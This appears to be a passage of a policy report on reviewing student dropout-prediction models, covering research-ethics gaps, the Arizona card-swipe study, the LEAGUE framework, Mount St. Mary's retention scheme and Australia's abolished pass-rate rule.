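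HHS, the federal health department, takes this view of similar work in hospitals. According to its guidance, putting a practice into effect and collecting patient data for clinical or administrative purposes is not research, so it needs neither board review nor patients' consent under these regulations. A plan to publish does not by itself turn such work into research. The guidance predates the latest version of the Common Rule, but HHS says it still reflects its general thinking. According to the University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)* page, universities may extend these interpretations to education.

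The hospital examples are more reassuring than a dropout model because they involve practices already supported by evidence, such as a procedure known to reduce prescription errors. The evidence for calling flagged students is much weaker, but that does not bring the calls under the rule, because the definition depends on the purpose of the work.

According to HHS, a project may count as research if it introduces an untested intervention partly to gather scientific evidence on how well it works. A university that calls a random half of its flagged students to find out whether calls help may therefore need the board's approval, while one that calls all of them and never checks the results probably will not. The less informative project faces less scrutiny, but the board's review is no reason to avoid a trial.

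Another reason studies of past records often escape full review is that the Common Rule does not cover research on information that is not identifiable, as Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains. Information is not identifiable if the researcher cannot "readily" ascertain whose it is, which is an easier standard to meet than the European one described earlier. A study of identifiable records can still be exempt if researchers record the information without identities, do not contact the people and do not re-identify them, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*.

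The Congressional Research Service lists as a question for policymakers whether these protections are sufficient when researchers use identifiable private information to develop AI. Congress and the agencies had not resolved the question as of the service's April 2026 update.

The same gap exists outside the United States. Willis, Slade and Prinsloo (2016), in *Ethical oversight of student data in learning analytics*, compared review procedures at the University of South Africa, the Open University and Indiana University. They wrote that universities have clear processes for vetting studies that lead to publication, but little comparable oversight of internal work with student data. Under the University of Glasgow's *Guide to: Learning Analytics*, a project that staff began for internal purposes needs ethical approval if they later want to share it outside the university. A conference talk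 about past students can therefore need approval because of its audience, even though it affects students far less than a model used to decide who gets a call.

Washington State's research policy lets the university ask its research-protection office for an ethics review or risk assessment of a project outside the federal definition of research. That office would bring independence and experience with consent, but it would need help from advisers because a research board has no particular expertise in thresholds or caseloads.

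### How a study of past records can go live without a second review

The University of Arizona came close to this situation in 2018. Sudha Ram, a professor of management information systems, studied three years of identity card swipes by first-year students, whose cards work at almost 700 places on campus. If two students often swiped at the same place at about the same time, she counted them as probably knowing each other. She then measured whether each student's social circle was shrinking and how regular their routine was.

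*Researcher Looks at 'Digital Traces' to Help Students* (Blue, 2018), an article from the university's communications office, reports that 12 weeks into the semester, these measures identified 85 to 90% of the students who later left. This figure is the model's recall. The article does not report how many of the students who stayed would have been wrongly flagged.

Students did not know that anyone was analysing their swipes, according to AZPM's *Student ID Card Research Raises Privacy Concerns* (2018). The university had removed names, card numbers and place names. In Arizona Sonora News' *UA's lack of transparency sparks concern*, the director of the university's research-protection programme said that collecting the data had not needed board approval. Ram submitted the part of the data she used to the board, which found it unidentifiable because it had "no direct identifiers". The lack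 of direct identifiers is weak reassurance for records of movement, since four known times were enough to single out most pupils in the Japanese e-book logs described earlier.

Ram hoped that universities would eventually use the method, and said that predictions about individuals would go only to each student's adviser. Using it on current students would therefore have required identifying them, which the research data were supposed to prevent. The university was already giving colleges lists of the 20% of students most at risk, based on other data. A senior administrator told AZPM that the university might add the card data. She said this would involve "a larger campus conversation", with notice to students and a chance to opt out, but she did not describe a formal review that the university would have had to complete.

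A university could go from research to live use in a few steps:

1. In March, a researcher gets an exemption to study coded records of students who entered between 2018 and 2023. The plan includes no contact with anyone.
2. The researcher finds a model that predicts departure well and publishes it.
3. In August, the advising office runs the model on this year's students, using their names.
4. Advisers start calling the students with the highest scores.

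Washington State requires approval for any amendment to an exempt project before the change takes effect. The researcher would need this approval to contact the students in the study. But the advising office has not amended the study. It uses different students' records for a purpose that does not count as research, so the board has nothing to approve. The published paper states that the model passed an ethics review, so everyone involved may believe that it did.

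The new review therefore has to start with the new use. The University of Pittsburgh's procedure allows this, because staff can ask a data review committee to approve a use of student data whether or not it is research. *Recommendation on Data Use* (Labrinidis, 2024), a draft memo by the committee's chair, covers Dropout Detective, a commercial add-on that monitors activity on the course website and alerts advisers. The committee found that the tool met the university's data principles, and noted the vendor's statements that it did not sell student data or use them to train AI models. A review of a dropout tool should also examine how often its alerts are wrong.

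### The LEAGUE framework and a lower threshold

Varadaraju and Vijayakumar (2026) propose a fuller procedure in *Beyond Compliance*. Their framework, LEAGUE, is named after the six subjects a university should examine: lawfulness, equity, agency, governance, utility and ethics by design. "Agency" covers whether students understand how their data is used and can contest it. "Utility" covers whether the system has enough educational benefit to justify the data it uses. Reviewers map the data and the people affected, work through the six subjects, and record the risks and safeguards. They then approve the system, send it back for revision, pilot it or pause it, and reassess it once it is in use.

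The four possible decisions are better than a simple yes or no. A pilot would have suited Washington State's model, which had plausible benefits but no evidence of success. A pause is useful later, if a working system starts to produce strange results.

Varadaraju and Vijayakumar illustrate the framework with an invented early-alert system for large first-year courses. Each week the system scores students from 0 to 100 based on four warning signs: no login for seven days, two missing assignments, attendance below 75%, and a course average below 70%. Students who score 60 or more appear on the dashboard of an adviser, who should contact them within 48 hours. The framework's governance questions include who may change that threshold. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar warn that lowering it from 60 to 40 could drastically increase the number of flags and should not be done informally.

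They do not say how many points each sign is worth. Suppose each is worth 25 and the courses have 2,000 students.

| Warning signs | Score | Students | Flagged at 60? | Flagged at 40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 100 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Three | 75 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 50 | 240 | No | Yes |
| One | 25 | 500 | No | No |
| None | 0 | 1,160 | No | No |

The cut raises the number of flags from 100 to 340. If an adviser needs 15 minutes to read a record and write a suitable message, the weekly work grows from 25 hours to 85. Four advisers doing nothing else for two working days would have only about 64 hours, so they could no longer meet the 48-hour limit. They would probably stop reading the records and send everyone the same message, so changing one number would have made a reviewed decision nearly automatic.

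The lower threshold also changes the meaning of a flag. A student needs three warning signs to be flagged at 60 but only two at 40, and a week of flu could produce both a missing login and two missing assignments. In this example, lowering the threshold from 60 to 51 would have had no effect, while lowering it to 50 would have added all 240 students. Reviewers should therefore ask how many students a change affects, because the size of the threshold change is a poor guide to that number.

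LEAGUE does not specify which answers should lead to approval and which to a pause, so a committee that wants a system can discuss all six subjects and approve it anyway. It suggests assigning equity to institutional research, so at Washington State the office that built the model would have checked it for bias. Varadaraju and Vijayakumar also include a table in which only their own framework covers all six subjects. They give the GDPR no credit for ethics at the design stage, although it requires data protection by design. They acknowledge that LEAGUE is an unvalidated conceptual model and does not replace fairness testing or legal advice.

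### A checklist before launch

The following list combines LEAGUE's questions with the problems at Washington State and the gaps in research review. A university should answer each point in writing before staff see any scores.

1. **Purpose.** State who may see the score, what they may do because of it and what they may not do.
2. **Need.** Compare the model with a simple rule, such as calling everyone with low midterm grades, on the records of past students.
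3. **Data.** List each source and the reason for using it. Leave out any source that students would not expect the university to use in this way, unless there is a strong reason to keep it and the university tells them.
4. **Errors.** Count the missed leavers and wrong flags at the planned threshold, for each main group of students and each point in the term when staff will see scores.
5. **Response.** Let advisers try the system on past cases. Check that they have time for the expected number of flags and know where to send students they cannot help. Approve the wording of messages too, because at one Australian university cited by Kane and Davis, some staff responded to alerts by emailing students threats of failure.
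6. **Notice.** Tell students about the score in plain language, and give them a way to correct the data and question the result.
7. **Reviewers.** Include students and at least one person from outside the university. The people who built or bought the model should answer questions but not vote, and the reviewers must be able to refuse.
8. **Changes.** Set a date for reassessment and name someone who can pause the system. Require a new review if the university changes the predicted outcome, the threshold, the data, the people who see the score or the intervention.

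In the European Union, a university can use many of these answers in the impact assessments that the law may require. An exemption from a research board does not cover any of the eight points.

If the university cannot yet answer the second point, or does not know whether its help works, it should pilot the system with a comparison group. If it has not completed the fourth or sixth, it should revise the system first, because even a pilot flags some students wrongly and uses real students' data. Washington State's new model would need its own full review under the eighth point. The same office built it for the same advisers, but it predicts a different outcome, and the university plans to add course-website data that the first model did not use.

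## Removing students who seem likely to fail: Mount St. Mary's University and Australia's pass-rate rule

Washington State wanted its model to help students stay, but a university can also use a list of likely dropouts to decide whom to remove. In 2015 the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland tried to do this with a survey of new students. Australia withdrew government funding from students who had failed more than half their units, a rule it extended to public universities in 2022 and abolished two years later. Neither case depended on a dropout model, because Mount St. Mary's relied on staff to choose the students and Australia used a simple count of failed units.

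### The survey at Mount St. Mary's

Mount St. Mary's, a private Catholic university, had just under 1,700 undergraduates, according to *Mount St. Mary's president resigns in the wake of "bunnies" comment* (Scott, 2016). About a quarter of its new students did not reach their second year. Its president, Simon Newman, had previously worked in private equity.

The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, revealed the plan in January 2016. Its article, *Mount President's Attempt to Improve Retention Rate Included Seeking Dismissal of 20-25*, copied on the website of the free-speech group FIRE, shows that staff and students were given different accounts of the survey. In July 2015, instructors on a first-year course were told that it would help the university develop better measures for admitting students. The students, who took it during orientation on 22 August, read that it would help them discover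 more about themselves and that there were "no wrong answers".

A former philosophy lecturer told Scott in an interview that the questions covered depression and family money troubles. The New Republic's *This university compares at-risk students to cuddly bunnies, and has a plan* adds that the survey asked for students' identification numbers, so the university could link the answers to individuals.

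The evening before the survey, Newman emailed the provost, David Rehm, that his "short term goal" was for 20 to 25 people to leave by 25 September. The university would count its students for the federal government on that date and measure its retention rate from that count. Newman expected the departures to raise retention by 4–5%.

An invented class of 450, of whom 340 would return for a second year, shows how this would work.

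| | Students counted | Students who return | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves before the count | 450 | 340 | 75.6% |
| 25 leave, none of whom would have returned | 425 | 340 | 80.0% |
| 25 leave, 10 of whom would have returned | 425 | 330 | 77.6% |
| 25 leave, 18 of whom would have returned | 425 | 322 | 75.8% |

The retention rate rises in every case, although the university never keeps any extra students. In the last row, it loses 18 students who would have stayed, and the rate still rises slightly. The rate goes up whenever the students who leave early would have returned at a lower rate than the class as a whole. A president judged on retention therefore has little reason to worry about removing students who would have stayed.

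### How staff stopped the plan

Rehm forwarded the email to a few colleagues. Josh Hochschild, then a dean, replied that using the survey to choose students to dismiss would be unethical. Leona Sevick, the associate provost, pointed out that university rules allowed dismissal for missing classes or causing a disturbance, but not because staff expected a student to fail. The survey went ahead despite their objections.

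In September, Newman asked Greg Murry, who ran the first-year course, for a list of students whose instructors thought they would not finish the year. Murry told the newspaper he had replied that the university knew too little and might remove students who would succeed. According to Murry, Newman accepted that there would be "some collateral damage" and told him, "You just have to drown the bunnies." The newspaper's sources said the president's office extended the deadline to 2 October to collect more names, but nobody supplied any. The plan never took effect.

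Newman apologised for his language but defended the plan. In Associated Press' *2 college faculty fired in scandal over freshman*, he describes it as a way to find students who needed help within their first six weeks. The university would offer them support and fully refund the tuition of any who chose to leave. After an investigation with the board's lawyers, the chairman of the trustees took the same view in Mount St. Mary's University's *Message from the Chairman of the Board of Trustees* and accused a small group of staff and recent graduates of trying to force Newman out.

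The refund is the best part of this defence, because a student who is certain to leave is better off going in September with their money back than in May with a debt. But Newman had chosen how many students should leave, and by what date, before any student answered a survey question. An offer made for students' benefit could have stayed open until Christmas, since the date mattered only for the university's statistics.

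Even a voluntary offer can push out a student who would have done well. Grace Wagler told Scott that in her first year she called her mother in tears every day, and that she would have left if someone had told her the university was a bad fit. A faculty adviser helped her instead, and she was in her third year when the scandal broke.

People made every decision at Mount St. Mary's, so a rule against fully automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, would probably not have stopped the plan. The plan's purpose was wrong, and careful review of each student's case could not have corrected that, because the reviewer would still have been choosing whom to push out. In the EU, purpose limitation would have been a more useful objection, because the university had told students the survey was for self-discovery. Staff stopped the plan by refusing to produce a list, and they could object to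 its purpose because they knew what Newman wanted it for.

Some of the critics lost their posts for speaking out. In early February 2016, Newman removed Rehm as provost and dismissed Ed Egan, the newspaper's adviser, and Thane Naberhaus, a tenured philosopher who had criticised Newman's policies. *Purge at the Mount* (Jaschik, 2016) reports that the dismissal letter accused Naberhaus of breaking a "duty of loyalty" and barred him from campus. Reviewers who can lose their jobs for disagreeing do not really have the authority to reach a different result.

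Newman reinstated both men within days, but the faculty still voted 87 to 3 to ask him to resign, as Associated Press' *The Latest* (2016) reports. A student-government poll, by contrast, showed strong support for his leadership, according to The EDU Ledger's *Mount St. Mary's President Brings it to Tumultuous Crossroads*. The university's accreditor then demanded answers about its integrity, admissions and treatment of staff, and Newman resigned on 29 February. FIRE's *Mount St. Mary's University President Simon Newman Resigns After Accreditor Questions Commitment* argues that he would almost certainly have stayed president after the original story if he had left his critics in their jobs. That seems likely, so his resignation is weak evidence that universities suffer consequences for planning to remove students.

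### How Australia's pass-rate rule worked

Most domestic undergraduates at Australia's public universities have a Commonwealth supported place. The federal government pays part of the cost and lends students the money for their own share. It also makes loans, called FEE-HELP, to students who pay full fees. The pass-rate rule made both kinds of help conditional on students' results. The rule had applied to private institutions since 2018, and the government extended it to students starting courses at public universities from 1 January 2022, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction* to a Senate report on the rule's abolition.

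For a bachelor's degree or higher, a student lost support if they had taken at least eight units of the course and failed to complete more than half of them. For lower-level courses, such as diplomas, the rule applied after four units. A full-time student normally takes eight units a year.

Norton (2020), in *Should students lose Commonwealth support for failing to complete subjects?*, explains that the rule counted failed units across the whole course. A student who failed four of eight units in the first year kept their funding, because passing exactly half was enough. If the student then failed three of the next four, they had failed seven of twelve, or 58%, and lost their funding.

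A unit could count against a student who had not failed it. Each unit has a census date, after which the student owes the fee. A student who withdrew after that date counted as not completing the unit, even if the university agreed to record no academic penalty.

A student who lost support could pay the full fee upfront, move to another course or leave. The count started again if the student began a new bachelor's degree. For lower-level courses, Norton read the law as carrying failures over from one course to the next at the same institution, which would have been harsher on students who already had weaker school results.

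The rule had an exception for special circumstances, including illness, a death in the family, a change in employment, natural disasters and other circumstances the university considered relevant. But the problem had to be beyond the student's control, have its full effect on or after the census date, and make it impracticable to complete the unit. Charles Darwin University's *Genuine engagement in study* says the university would not count such units. If it left out two of the seven failed units in the example above, the student would have failed five of ten units and would keep the funding.

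The exception did not cover many understandable problems. Norton thought that trouble adapting to university life would probably not count as beyond a student's control. A student whose depression was already severe in the second week could also fail to qualify, because the effect came before the census date. At Monash University, 331 students triggered the rule and 18 received exemptions, according to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. A staff union told senators that the application process discouraged students from applying.

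### How many students it affected

In a statement published by the Australian Department of Education (2023), the education minister, Jason Clare, said that the rule had "hit" 13,000 students at 27 universities, which is the figure most often quoted. He also said that it had forced 1,350 students at Western Sydney University alone to quit that year.

The national figure came from a survey by Universities Australia, which represents the universities. The students it counted as "affected" included those who had changed degree, had their enrolment restricted or been reinstated, so it does not show how many lost funding. Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, by opposition senators, rightly objects that the figure also does not show how many lost their places. The rule did not require universities to report that number.

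Figures from individual universities show more clearly who was affected:

- At Newcastle, the rule affected more than 1,000 students, over 75% of them in enabling courses, which prepare people for a degree.
- At La Trobe, 151 students lost their places in 12 months.
- At Western Sydney, students from poorer backgrounds were 40% more likely than those from richer ones to be excluded from their chosen course.

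Nationally, Indigenous students were about twice as likely as other students to be affected by the pass-rate rule, according to the government review that recommended abolishing it. Clark (2023) summarises the review in *Higher Education Support Amendment (Response to the Australian Universities Accord Interim Report)*.

### The dispute over abolishing it

Supporters of the rule wanted to stop students from building up large debts for courses they were unlikely to finish. Dan Tehan, the minister who had introduced it at public universities, also argued that it put pressure on universities, which could otherwise keep collecting fees from failing students without helping them. The opposition senators accepted that some universities dealt with failing students properly, but wanted a safeguard against those that did not. They proposed keeping the rule but applying it only after two years of full-time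 study.

The concern about debt was reasonable, but universities already had procedures for students who were failing. In a sample of their policies collected in 2018 for a report by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, failing more than half the units in one semester nearly always led to a warning or formal intervention. If the failures continued, the student had to show why the university should not exclude them. Norton points out that the new rule mainly changed how students got a second chance. Universities could previously consider everything they knew about a student, but now had to apply a narrow legal test.

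The Grattan report also found that more than half of students who started a new course after failing at least half their earlier units eventually got a degree. This is a good reason not to give up on such students, but it is weaker evidence against the rule, which let bachelor's students move to a new course with government support. Norton noted that nobody had studied students who stayed in the same course after failing that often, and the rule affected them most directly.

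On 19 October 2023, the Senate voted to abolish the pass-rate rule (Universities Australia, *Universities Accord legislation passes Senate*, 2023). The change took effect on 1 January 2024, and students who had lost their eligibility got it back, according to ANU's *Low Completion Rate*.

### What a simple count could not take into account

Anyone could calculate the result of the pass-rate rule from a student's transcript, so students could easily check whether the university had applied it correctly. The rule had no hidden weights and did not use race or postcode. It would have met many of the demands critics make of dropout models. The EU's AI Act would generally not cover such a rule, because people wrote it by hand.

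But even a correct count of failed units can be a poor reason to withdraw a student's funding. Suppose one student fails all four units in her first semester, gets treatment for an illness and passes three of four in her second. Another passes all four in his first semester and fails all four in his second.

| | First semester | Second semester | Total failed | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 4 of 4 failed | 1 of 4 failed | 5 of 8 | Stops, unless an exception applies |
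| Second student | None failed | 4 of 4 failed | 4 of 8 | Continues |

The recovering student loses her funding, while the one who has just started failing keeps his. An adviser who looked briefly at both records would see the problem. A dropout model might also distinguish between the two students if its predictors included recent grades, but it would make its own errors and be harder to explain.

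The same count could also affect rich and poor students differently. The University of Sydney told senators that students from affluent backgrounds could stay in their course by paying upfront. According to Norton, government advice on the equivalent loan rule suggested that students might restore their pass rate this way. The first student in the table would need to pass two more units, bringing her total to five failures in ten. She could not do this if she were unable to afford the full fee for both units, although a separate test of academic suitability might have stopped even a student who could pay.

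Any university that attaches an automatic consequence to a score or a count can expect similar problems. Showing students the calculation helps them find errors, but it does not let staff make an exception for a student with a good reason. To allow exceptions, someone has to hear the student before funding stops and be free to consider reasons the rule does not cover. The university also needs to record how many students lose funding and what happens to them, which Australia did not require.

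### The duty to identify and support students

The law that abolished the pass-rate rule also required every approved higher-education provider to have, and follow, a policy for identifying and supporting students at risk of failing their units. When Parliament considered the law, a breach could bring a civil penalty of $18,780. The requirement appears to be still in force as of December 2026.

The details are in the Australian Government's *Higher Education Provider Amendment (Support for Students Policy) Guidelines 2023* (2023), which took effect on 1 April 2024. A university must publish its policy and review it every year. The policy has to explain how the university will proactively offer help to students it has identified as at risk, including those who:

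- have not used its support services before;
- have already failed a unit in the course;
- have hardly taken part, for example by attending no classes and opening no online material.

The university must also explain how it will tell students who ask for help before the census date that their fee becomes due on that date. Under the old rule, students who did not know about the date could miss the chance to withdraw.

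A failed unit could count towards losing funding under the old rule, but now it is a reason for the university to offer help. A university could meet this duty without a dropout model by using a list of students who have failed a unit or never logged in. A tutor could draw up that list from existing records.

The duty has two weaknesses. First, universities must report each year on how well their support works, but the guidelines ask for "qualitative" information, so a university could describe a few satisfied students without comparing them with other students. Second, identifying the right students does not guarantee that support will help them, as the Amsterdam trial showed.

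The guidelines also put identifying students at risk in the same paragraph as assessing whether a student is suitable to continue. That paragraph doesn't prevent a university from using one list for both purposes. A student who responds to an offer of help by admitting she is overwhelmed might reasonably worry that this will count against her. The university should state in its policy that it won't, or explain when it might.

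### When staff turn an alert into a threat

An offer of help also depends on what staff write. Lawson, Beer and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of 'at risk' students using learning analytics*, studied an early-alert system at CQUniversity, a regional Australian university. The system used student data to identify students who might be at risk so that teaching staff could contact them. Some staff sent emails that threatened students with failure.

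Those staff may have meant to shock students into working, but a student who already doubts that she belongs at university could read "you are going to fail this course" as advice to leave, as Wagler says she would have. A system built for support can therefore lead students to leave, as Newman wanted, even if nobody running it intends that.

Part of the problem was that staff chose both whether to write and what to say. Removing that choice would create a different problem, because a standard message would not reflect what a tutor knows about a student. A university could give staff a tested template, let them add to it, and read a sample of the messages they send each term. It should check in particular that each message offers specific help, such as a named person and a time to meet. The 2024 guidelines call for an offer of support, so a bare threat would not satisfy them.

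### The duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose some of their automated decisions. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 adds this duty to the Australian Privacy Principles, the main rules in the federal Privacy Act. The duty applies when:

- a computer program makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one;
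- the program uses personal information about the individual;
- the decision could reasonably be expected to affect that person's rights or interests significantly.

The organisation's privacy policy must then state what kinds of personal information the programs use, what kinds of decisions they make alone, and what kinds they substantially contribute to.

This covers more than Article 22 of the GDPR. If a scholarship committee relies on a dropout score but makes the final decision itself, the university may still have to disclose the program's role. The law also covers any computer program, not just AI, so it would include software that counted failed units and stopped a student's funding. It applies to benefits as well as losses, so a score that determines who gets a bursary would probably have a significant enough effect to be covered, while one that leads only to a phone call probably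 would not.

The duty requires only disclosure and gives students no right to an individual notice, an explanation of their own score or a review by a person. A university could have described the pass-rate count accurately in its privacy policy and then stopped a student's funding the next day.

The duty also does not bind every university directly. The federal Privacy Act covers the Australian National University, which was established by federal law, and private universities such as Bond. It generally excludes state authorities, and most public universities operate under state laws. New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland have their own privacy laws covering their public universities.

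However, the support guidelines may extend the federal duty to those universities for some of their data. Under section 21A, every provider must follow the Australian Privacy Principles when it handles student information obtained for the support duty. Those principles will include the new disclosure rule from 10 December. A state university may therefore have to disclose that its software uses attendance data to help decide who gets intensive support, if it collects those data to identify students at risk. It is less clear whether section 21A covers grades, because the university collected them to award degrees.
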